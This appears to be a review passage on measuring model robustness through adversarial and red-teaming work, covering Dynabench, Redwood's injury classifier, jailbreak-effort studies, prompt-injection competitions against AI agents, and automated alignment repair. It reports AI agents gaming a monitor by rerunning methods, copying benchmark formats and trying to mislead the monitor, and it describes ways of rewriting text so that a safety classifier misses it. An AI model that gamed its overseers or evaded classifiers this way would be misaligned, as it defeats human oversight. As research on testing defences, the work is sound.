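Writers need more time as models become harder to fool. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their attempt to write 100 questions on Dynabench for a workshop competition. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. They spent almost 30 hours on the task and had 45 successes on Dynabench, not counting two that came from their own mistakes. Working alone, they needed about 26 minutes per success. In pairs, they needed 46 minutes of combined working time per success, partly because they disagreed about what would fool the model.

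The scoring rule also caused trouble. Dynabench compared the words in the model's answer with those in the writer's answer:

F1 = 2 × number of shared words / (words in model's answer + words in writer's answer)

The model's answer counted as correct if its word-overlap score was above 0.4. One question asked what a film producer was working on. The correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model left out "A sequel to". The two answers share four words, so the score is 2 × 4 / (4 + 7) = 0.73, and the model passed despite naming the wrong film. Romero Diaz and colleagues found ten such mistakes in their 100 questions. The randomised experiment used the same threshold to award bonuses, so some of its workers may also have fooled the model without receiving a bonus.

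The team learned to exploit the model's preference for short answers by asking for the "full location" of a story. They admit that many of the questions that fooled the model were unnatural and probably of little use in practice, and they suggest that the site also score how natural a question is.

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave question writers a language-model assistant that suggested questions as they worked. Writers could accept, change or reject each suggestion, much as AdaTest users do when writing behavioural tests. Across 20 experimental settings, the assistants increased writing speed by over 30% and the rate at which questions fooled the model by more than five times. Faster writing makes a dataset cheaper. The benefit of the higher success rate is less clear, because in the randomised experiment, successful questions alone made poor training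 data. Suggestions that help people exploit one weakness repeatedly could make the sample even more skewed.

### From one dataset to a shared service

The platform grew beyond its original four tasks. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) let researchers upload models to be scored on the site for accuracy, robustness, memory use and speed. Researchers can therefore run old models on new test rounds, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can compare results on a changing benchmark. *Dynatask* (2022) provided software for others to set up their own tasks.

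All of these experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, so their error rates and costs are historical. GPT-3, given only a few examples to learn from, scored barely above chance on Adversarial NLI, and in 2021 Kiela and colleagues cited this as evidence of how far models were from human performance. That score is no longer evidence about the best models. The finding about skewed samples should last longer, since it depends on which examples people keep and not on how strong the model is. Kiela and colleagues also predicted that expert linguists would become essential as models improved. Romero Diaz and colleagues needed 26 minutes for each success, which suggests that even experts would soon need better tools.

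## Tool-assisted attackers and the injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave its attackers a tool that suggested changes to a text, whereas the linguists who wrote questions for Dynabench had to think of every trick themselves. Redwood timed its attackers with and without the tool. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project. High-stakes reliability here means avoiding even one catastrophic failure while a system is in use. High average accuracy does not guarantee this, because some failures are too rare to appear in training or occur only on unusual inputs.

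Ziegler and colleagues assume that people can recognise a catastrophe when they see one but cannot check everything a system produces. A company might pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that follow. It therefore has to train a model to apply the same judgement.

### Filtering a story generator

The team wanted a kind of failure that people without special training could recognise, so it chose injuries in stories. The system is given three sentences of a story (the prompt) and must write one more (the completion) without injuring anyone. A completion is injurious if it introduces a new injury to a person or animal, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also count.

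A generator trained on fan fiction proposes completions, and a classifier scores how likely each one is to be injurious. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler explained that the system draws completions until the classifier accepts one or 100 have been rejected. A catastrophic failure is an injurious completion that the classifier accepts.

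The classifier rejects any completion whose predicted probability of injury is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more injuries but also rejects more harmless completions. People compared pairs of completions, and the team used their choices to find the lowest threshold that did not noticeably reduce quality. That threshold was about 0.2%, so even a completion with a 1% predicted probability of injury was rejected. In a direct comparison, readers preferred the filtered completions about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

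At this threshold, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless completions. That is acceptable for a story generator, which can always generate another sentence, but a medical chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be much less useful.

### Three rounds of attack

Redwood trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt with its completion. It then collected adversarial examples in three rounds and added each round's examples to the training data.

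In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a website that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it was injurious and it scored below 5%. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the third round, contractors used the new tool to rewrite injurious snippets until they scored below 5%. Human labellers then judged the examples from every round.

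| Round | Snippets added to training | Judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The writers believed that all of their snippets were injurious, but the labellers agreed on fewer than half. If the team had labelled every snippet and paraphrase "injurious", it would have trained the classifier on thousands of wrong labels.

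On the website, the tool highlighted in yellow the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible substitutes from a separate language model, ranked by how much each would lower the score. Contractors could insert words in the same way or edit the text freely. The tool could not determine whether the sentence still described an injury, so contractors had to judge that.

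Ziegler and colleagues published one session in detail. The attacker began with a character who expects to search more than a hundred bodies in a building. The table shows some of the steps.

| Time | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | Starting text | 67% |
| 3:42 | Many suggested substitutes | 6.6% |
| 3:42 | New clause written by hand | 11% |
| 3:46 | Suggested substitutes and insertions | 0.59% |
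| 3:46 | Ending edited by hand | 7.2% |
| 3:48 | More suggested substitutes | 0.34% |
| 3:50 | Final edits by hand and with the tool | 0.2% |

The attacker's own edits twice raised the score, and the tool's suggestions brought it down again. By 3:49, the character was talking about "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies". A reader could take this as a search among the dead or as a figure of speech, so the rewriting had made the injury less clear to people as well as to the classifier.

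### Minutes per successful attack

To see what each round contributed, the team compared four classifiers: the baseline and one trained after each round. All four were trained on the same number of snippets because the team removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one it added.

Contractors attacked these classifiers with the tool over 14 days. Each day, the team randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without saying which one it was. Contractors clocked in, and the website clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Their snippets had to score below the strict final threshold. Two other contractors checked each injury, and a third settled any disagreement. The team divided the total time by the number of successes, so the result included time spent on failed attempts.

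In a smaller experiment, contractors attacked the baseline and the final classifier with and without the tool. The table gives the average minutes per success, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Adversarial training about doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, both with and without the tool. Without the tool, the time increased 2.2-fold (interval 1.5 to 3.5). The tool reduced the time by 35% for the baseline and 41% for the final classifier, which offset most of the benefit of training. Contractors with the tool broke the final classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than the 20 minutes they needed to break the baseline without it.

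Doubling the time needed to find a failure also offers little protection against a persistent attacker. At these rates, someone with the tool would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, down from 37.

The final classifier rejected most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions. Snippets that fooled the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier versions, so the training seems to have removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

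### What two misses can show

Ziegler and colleagues also measured how often their classifiers fail on ordinary stories, which attack times don't show. They collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries, and labellers judged 2,447 of them injurious. The final classifier and the baseline, which had no adversarial training, each missed two of these.

Two misses in 2,447 is a rate of 0.08%, but the true rate could be higher. The 95% upper confidence limit is the miss rate p at which a test of this size would produce two or fewer misses only 5% of the time:

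(1 − p)^2447 + 2447 × p × (1 − p)^2446 + (2447 × 2446 / 2) × p² × (1 − p)^2445 = 0.05

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two misses. The solution is p = 0.26%, so the classifier could be missing as many as one injury in 390. Even with no misses, the upper limit would have been 0.12%, or about one in 820.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied contractors for the project, described the aim as 99.999% reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 0.001% of injuries, the team would have needed to test it on about 300,000 injurious snippets and have it catch every one. Only 2.4% of the test snippets were injurious, so labellers would have had to read about 12 million snippets to find that many.

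They would also have had to make far fewer mistakes. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 of the test snippets, and some of the misses were doubtful. One of the final classifier's two misses was the line "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which the researchers thought probably referred to an injury or illness, though they noted that the character might have been drunk.

A user of the system would care more about how many accepted sentences are injurious. Ziegler and colleagues estimated 3.0 per 100,000 for the baseline and 2.2 for the final classifier, with upper limits of 7.0 and 5.6. They gave extra weight to prompts whose completions the classifier rarely accepts. If it accepts one in 20 completions of a prompt, that prompt gets a weight of 20, because in use the system would keep generating completions until one passed. One undetected miss on such a prompt could raise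 the estimate considerably, so the researchers warn that the true uncertainty is probably larger than their intervals indicate.

The test also could not show whether adversarial training helped on ordinary stories. If training had halved the baseline's miss rate, the team would have expected one miss instead of two, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### What attack time adds

The random test could not detect the difference in how hard the two classifiers were to break. Both missed two injuries in that test, but attackers took twice as long to break the final classifier, and the intervals for the two attack times with the tool do not overlap.

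Finding failures with the tool also takes much less work than reading through sentences the classifier accepted. At the baseline's estimated failure rate, a person would have to read about 33,000 accepted sentences to find one injury. At ten seconds a sentence, that would take more than 90 hours, compared with 13 minutes for a contractor with the tool. But the two methods find different failures, because contractors could write completions that the generator would almost never produce.

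The result also depends on who is attacking. Most of the contractors' successes involved indirect injuries, such as a remark implying that somebody had died earlier. One researcher used the same tool for about an hour and got the classifier to accept a sentence beginning "His heart exploded, and he died instantly". Ziegler and colleagues say that researchers found more serious failures partly because they used different strategies. The 26-minute average therefore measures how long these contractors took to find any failure that met the definition, and is weak evidence of how long an expert would need to find a serious one.

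### The team's reassessment

In September 2022, Ziegler, the paper's lead author, took a more critical view of the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under his username (dmz, 2022). He reported that the team had wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Random samples still contained failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. Serious failures also remained. After the paper came out, a colleague used the tool to write another passage with an unmistakable death. It took about 40 minutes, and the classifier scored the passage at only 0.10%.

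The team said its original blog post had been too positive and had given a misleading impression of what the team had achieved. In a notice added to that post, it also said it no longer fully stood by its views on some design questions, such as whether filtering a generator's output is enough or engineers should train the generator itself to be reliable.

The team did not withdraw the measured increase in attack time, but Ziegler now interpreted it more narrowly. He suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the team's own attacks, which would not protect it from other kinds of attack. In a follow-up test with an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier labelled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although most were injurious. It had apparently learned to give such texts slightly higher injury scores, enough for the very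 strict threshold to catch some of them, without learning to recognise the injuries.

The *Takeaways* post suggests several reasons. The classifier was small and trained on only a few thousand adversarial examples. The team told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, which encouraged borderline cases. The team also updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep using the same simple tactics. Ziegler proposed rewarding contractors for snippets with more serious injuries and retraining after many small batches, much as Wallace and colleagues had done over 20 rounds.

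He did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work, since these choices might explain the weak results. He still thought the attack tool was strong and guessed that it would save much more time in finding serious failures. The team had not measured this or tested whether the highlighting or the ranked substitutes helped more.

### Effort as a measure since 2025

More recent work measures how much effort people need to "jailbreak" a language model, which means getting it to give answers that its developer has tried to prevent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this effort in expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of requests about biological misuse on one system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the other.

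Some of this difference reflects what attackers already knew. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the longer one required a new technique. If nobody had published the first weakness, that system would have taken longer to break without being any more robust. AISI also found that times varied greatly between developers, and between biological misuse and other subjects for the same model, so the attack time for one kind of request is weak evidence of the time for another.

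In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers instead counted how many attempts attackers needed per success. Forty people attacked the model o1-preview at five settings that controlled how much computing it used to reason before answering. The researchers randomised the order of the settings and hid them from the attackers. The average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest setting to 22.6 at the highest. The three settings in between averaged 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9, but each average rests on only 20 successful prompts, so the small differences among these three are probably due to chance. When the researchers tried successful prompts at the other settings, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest setting and 19% at the highest.

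Counting attempts avoids having to time people, but one attempt may take seconds and another an hour of preparation. In a large public programme, it is hard to measure how many hours participants spend. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers estimated these hours from logs. They divided the logs into short periods of equal length, counted the periods in which a participant was active, and multiplied that count by the length of a period. They chose the length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey. Those reported hours may be too high.

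Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four versions of Anthropic's system for blocking dangerous answers about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Because the versions had received different amounts of testing, they mainly compared the number of high-risk failures per query, which they expected to depend less on the amount of testing than other measures, including time.

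| Version | High-risk failures | Queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The production version has the lowest failure rate, and it does not achieve this by rejecting large numbers of harmless requests, as the injury classifier did. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of queries. But the comparison again depends on rare failures. If the production version were as easy to break as the previous generation, it would still have one failure or none in about 15% of such comparisons by chance. The programme's rules and half of the questions had also changed by then. Queries also differ in how much effort they take, so an attacker who sends thousands of automated variations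 lowers the failure rate without the system becoming more robust.

The same test can also look very different depending on which time is reported. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version and found one high-risk failure, but the attack that caused it took only 30 hours to develop. The total measures how much testing the system received, while the 30 hours is closer to what one successful attacker needs.

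Skill and tools still make a large difference. In the programme's tests of the two-stage version, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

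## People and automated systems compared at finding and fixing failures in language models

Language models can now attack other models with little human help, and can also propose and test repairs. Since 2025, several studies have compared them with people at both tasks. Fair comparisons are difficult, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers count.

### How people and programs search

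A human red teamer starts by choosing a goal, such as getting a shop's chatbot to reveal a customer's address. The red teamer then sends a message, reads the reply and changes approach, often over a long conversation. At the end, someone must judge whether the result is harmful, because revealing a real address is a different kind of failure from making one up.

An automated search usually receives its goal from people. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, whose comparison appears below, used a program that works in a loop:

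1. The program keeps a pool of earlier attacks with their scores.
2. It gives a sample of them to a language model, which writes new variants.
3. It tries each variant on the target system and records the response.
4. Another language model scores the result from 1 to 10, and the variant joins the pool.

The graded score matters because the program could not identify which failed attempts came close from a pass-or-fail result. AdaTest uses a similar loop to write behavioural tests, but a person chooses which tests to keep in each round.

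### Automation on a public practice site

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 400 days of records from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges, in many of which the user tries to extract protected information from a language model. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs the site.

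Their main measure is whether a user eventually solved a challenge. The table counts each user once for every challenge they tried.

| How the user worked | User–challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual attempts | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual attempts only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |

Users who automated at least part of their work solved 69.5% of their challenges. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones, and only 2% of all attempts succeeded.

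Users chose their own methods, so the higher success rate with automation does not show how much automation would help a given person. Someone who can write an attack program may also be more skilled or determined. The difference does not seem to arise because people used automation on easier challenges, since the success rate with automation was higher on 25 of the 30 challenges. Some of those rates, however, are based on only one or two users.

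The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation is a bigger problem. They first labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests and manual if it had ten or fewer. Someone who gave up after five tries counted as a manual failure, so the comparison partly measures persistence. For less obvious cases, they relied on two language models, which disagreed. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881. They accept that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

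When users solved a challenge, the median time was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. The paper describes manual work as about 5.2 times faster, but these medians give a ratio of 7.7. Neither ratio shows which method would be faster on the same challenge, because few people would write a program for a challenge they could solve quickly by hand.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs try the variations. This is plausible, but their data do not test it. Users who combined manual and automated methods did worse than those who used only automation, perhaps because many of them turned to automation after getting stuck.

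### Comparing a crowd with one search program

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. It may be hidden in an email or web page that the model reads. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

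The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. They could compare people with the search program in 29 scenarios where both had attacked the same defences and models.

| Attacker | Scenarios in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, up to 800 queries | 69% |
| Two other participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

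The researchers warn against reading this as a simple ranking. Entrants to an open competition range from experts to beginners, and some submit the same kind of attack repeatedly, so an average over all of them can understate how well skilled human attackers perform.

Combining everyone's results has the opposite effect, because a scenario counts as broken if even one person succeeds. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.95^100). The search program ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs would have improved its score considerably. Comparing the program with the best individual avoids this problem, but the difference between 75% and 69% is only about two scenarios. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the program followed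 the same procedure each time.

The program and the people in the competition both had to achieve the attacker's goal, but people scored only if the AI agent also completed the user's task. Nasr and colleagues dropped this extra requirement when they analysed the results, but participants had been trying to meet it. They also earned more points for shorter attacks, which may have kept some from using longer ones that would have worked.

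### Success per attempt and success per hour

Nasr and colleagues' other main warning is about the cost of each attempt. A program may make hundreds of attempts in the time a person takes to write a few. In the invented example below, a person and a program attack the same model, and the costs include labour and computing.

| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per hour | 20 | 1,000 |
| Successes per hour | 2 | 10 |
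| Success per attempt | 10% | 1% |
| Cost per hour | $100 | $600 |
| Cost per success | $50 | $60 |

The person's attempts succeed ten times as often, but the program finds five times as many successful attacks per hour. The person is slightly cheaper per success, although a modest fall in the price of computing would reverse that. Success per attempt matters most if the system blocks users after a few suspicious messages. A developer with a week left before release may care more about successes per hour. If the program's ten successes all exploit the same weakness and the person's two exploit different ones, the developer learns more from the person.

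Giving both sides the same number of queries removes only one of these differences. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model. Their program found 47 confirmed failures, while manual testing by experts found 12. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group needed fewer queries than the program. But the tasks differed, since Wei and colleagues counted failures across six categories, which rewards a broad search, and Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could achieve one specified goal. Matching the number of queries also does not account for how long the experts worked or how skilled they were.

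### A public competition on AI agents

A larger competition in late 2025 tested AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email or editing code. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 models in 41 scenarios. The attacker controlled one piece of outside material that the agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. In one scenario, the attacker tried to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer to the user.

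| | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 464 |
| Attempts | 271,588 |
| Attempts submitted for judging | 67,634 |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 |

These figures give a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. The second is higher because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it. Rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names and changed the models' order so that participants could not concentrate on a well-known product.

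These rates do not estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but a real attacker often would not. A few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the competition, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

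The date a model joins a competition can affect its result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition, held in March and April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. According to the paper, the organisers added OpenAI's o3 late, which may have inflated its measured attack success rate. By then, participants had presumably learned from attacking the other models.

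### An attacker trained by self-play

By July 2026, an automated attacker had outperformed people on scenarios from the Dziemian competition. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack other models. The attacking model earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and the defending models earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new weaknesses. This is a form of adversarial training in which the attacker learns too. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for a comparable training stage of its recent production models.

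To compare models with people, the researchers replaced the attacks that people had written for the competition with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did best. A secondary report, gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, gives the success rates as 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people.

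The gap is large, but it does not show that GPT-Red would beat the best human attackers. The human figure is an average, and people in the competition divided their time among many models and scenarios. GPT-Red could concentrate on one target and revise each attack before submitting it. The comparison also doesn't account for the cost of training and running GPT-Red or the cost of people's time.

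Wallace and colleagues say the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. In this test, people had already chosen the harmful goals, built the scenarios and decided which text an attacker could change. The researchers also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red achieved all three goals, including cancelling another customer's order, but people had chosen those goals and supplied a simulation for practice.

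*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls manual red teaming critical for discovering new kinds of attack, even as automated methods become more common. According to gmagazine, OpenAI accepts that attacks using images or several conversational turns still need human testers. GPT-Red's training included both kinds, so presumably it does not yet carry them out well enough.

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models. It reports that, on its hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had one sixth as many failures as the company's best production model from four months earlier. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the competition's human attacks on GPT-5.6, they found no genuine successes, but people had written those attacks for older models. Nasr and colleagues had shown that defences can resist a fixed set of attacks and still fail once attackers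 adapt, so GPT-5.6 also needs testing by people who can study its responses and try again.

### Who decides whether an attack worked

Every success rate above depends on a judge to decide what counts as success. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red teaming has no standard definition of success and argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it.

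Some outcomes are easy for a program to check. In the agent competition, a program compared the agent's actions with the harmful action the attacker wanted. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack, and the answer passed if every score exceeded 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the first and two used only the second. Dziemian and colleagues based the threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A stricter threshold would have reduced the number of successes, even with the same agents.

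Automatic judges can also make mistakes. Nasr and colleagues found such mistakes in their competition and had human judges rule on appeals. Appeals mainly correct successes wrongly marked as failures, since participants have little reason to report the reverse. For their main experiments, the researchers also checked successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit the scoring rule. One attacking program raised its score without producing meaningful evidence about the defence.

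Comparing overall success rates is a weak way to check an automated judge against people. *FERRET* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system. People judged 27.4% of 1,000 of its attacks successful, and the paper reports that this agrees with its automated results. But two judges could each mark 274 of the 1,000 attacks as successful and disagree on 548 of them, if they chose entirely different ones. Researchers need to compare the judges' decisions on each attack.

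A low rate of disagreement between human labellers can be misleading. In Redwood's injury project, the first two labellers disagreed on only 0.4% of the test snippets, but most snippets were plainly harmless, and the disagreements equalled 16% of the number finally judged injurious. Disagreement over attacks on language models may be higher or lower, depending on the harm. A program can confirm that an agent deleted a file, but only a specialist may know whether a technical answer would help someone cause injury. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automated judges because some of its goals required specialised expertise, though it says human evaluation would have been preferable.

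### Automated repair and human ideas

Models have begun to correct failures as well as find them. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report in *A3* that an AI agent, with minimal human intervention, reduced failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. A larger study in August 2026 compared automated repairs with ideas from experienced researchers.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten failures in a small open model, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucination and social bias. Five copies of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. A monitoring program checked that the method followed the rules, which banned using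 test data or answers copied from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents shared their results with one another.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

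If a model improves from 40% to 70%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve all the benchmarks evenly. A method that closes 50% of the gap on each of two benchmarks scores 50%, while a method that closes 90% on the first and 10% on the second scores 30%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

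For the comparison, 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea, which the team then implemented and used to train the model three times.

The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Neither the study nor Anthropic presents this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. This was a serious disadvantage. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general performance and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that a method made the model worse at mathematics could have trained the model more gently and tried again, as the agents did.

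The automated score is also the best of about 150 for each failure, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how well the chosen method works. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 50% of the gap, and random measurement error has a standard deviation of three percentage points. The highest measured score would be about 58%, even though all the methods are equally good.

In Anthropic's figures for deception, the automated researchers' advantage over humans depends heavily on how they are compared. Automated researchers closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while methods from six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But the automated average includes only the best method from each run, while the human average includes everyone's ideas. When Anthropic compares the best method from each side, the automated one is only 20% better.

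The evidence is stronger for the improvements than for the comparison with people. For all ten failures, the top automated method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and usually reduced failures in Petri, a tool that tests models through simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also gave each of 30 new automated runs one of the human ideas as a starting point. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents in both groups began by reading the same published work, and most of the agents' methods built on it. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods followed one approach from the literature. The result therefore does not show that human research was unnecessary.

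Automated repair, like automated attack, needs checking because an agent may raise its score without solving the problem. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code. The researchers excluded all 39 attempts. Their monitor used the same model as the agents, and they warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

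In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the researchers made this comparison with Petri, which Sonnet had also used to choose its solutions. The released model had also been trained on many problems outside the ten failures.

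The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which better fits the evidence. The agents could improve a model only because people had already described each failure and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues propose that people continue to choose or build these tests, let automated researchers search for promising repairs, and then refine the results. A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, so an automated researcher would have no score to improve.

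## What practitioners do and what they ask of robustness audits

In a company, the developers who decide whether a model is ready for use also do much of the work of finding and describing its failures. Tocchetti and colleagues knew of no study of how these developers deal with robustness in practice. For *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 such developers about finding, judging and fixing failures in vision models.

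### How developers decide that a model is ready

The participants were data scientists, data engineers and software engineers with at least three years' work experience, in fields such as X-ray diagnosis, airport luggage screening and fraud detection. Seven had worked on computer vision for years, seven had less than four years' experience with it, and four had built a vision model only a few times. The researchers asked them to describe what they would normally do, whereas developers in the earlier bird classifier study had a special tool.

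Each interview lasted about an hour and centred on an invented case in which a company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in. An intern has trained a model on photographs from the web to recognise bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms, and has since left. Participants had to decide whether the model was ready to release or needed improvement first. They saw its accuracy, some example photographs with the model's answers, and a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the model mistakes each class for another.

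The researchers had hidden several faults in the case. Web photographs of rooms tend to be bright, professional pictures of elegant interiors, while blind users would take ordinary photographs at home. Objects such as televisions and cats appeared in only some kinds of room, so the model could have learned to rely on them.

Most participants started with the confusion matrix and the most frequent mistakes. Only two raised robustness to natural changes. One pointed out that photographs taken with a phone on a cloudy day would be much darker than the training images. Several others were not concerned, because they would try to get representative training data anyway. But a test set taken from the same web photographs as the training images cannot reveal a failure on darker photographs, so a developer has to think about how people will use the system. Three quarters of the participants with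 moderate or long experience of computer vision discussed looking for hidden failures only after the interviewers prompted them.

Participants had no common rule for when a model was good enough. One wanted accuracy above 95% because the users were blind, and another wanted as much accuracy as possible. Others would have asked the client, or compared the model with an existing one or with how often people disagree about the same photographs. One participant stopped looking at saliency maps once accuracy reached 99.9%. The more experienced participants also excused some errors, such as rare ones, those a person might make, and those where the model's top predictions were nearly tied. Excusing an error changes what counts as a failure, but nobody had a precise way to weigh one error against another.

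Participants fixed failures mostly by trial and error. Experienced ones first tried other network designs, training settings and ways of processing the data, and looked at the images last. Less experienced ones tended to change the training data. Only three would have tested their explanation of a failure before retraining. One, suspecting that the model associated kitchens with white surfaces, would have masked everything except those surfaces in the photograph to see whether the model's confidence rose. Most would have made a change, retrained the model and checked whether its accuracy rose, which may improve the score without showing why the model failed.

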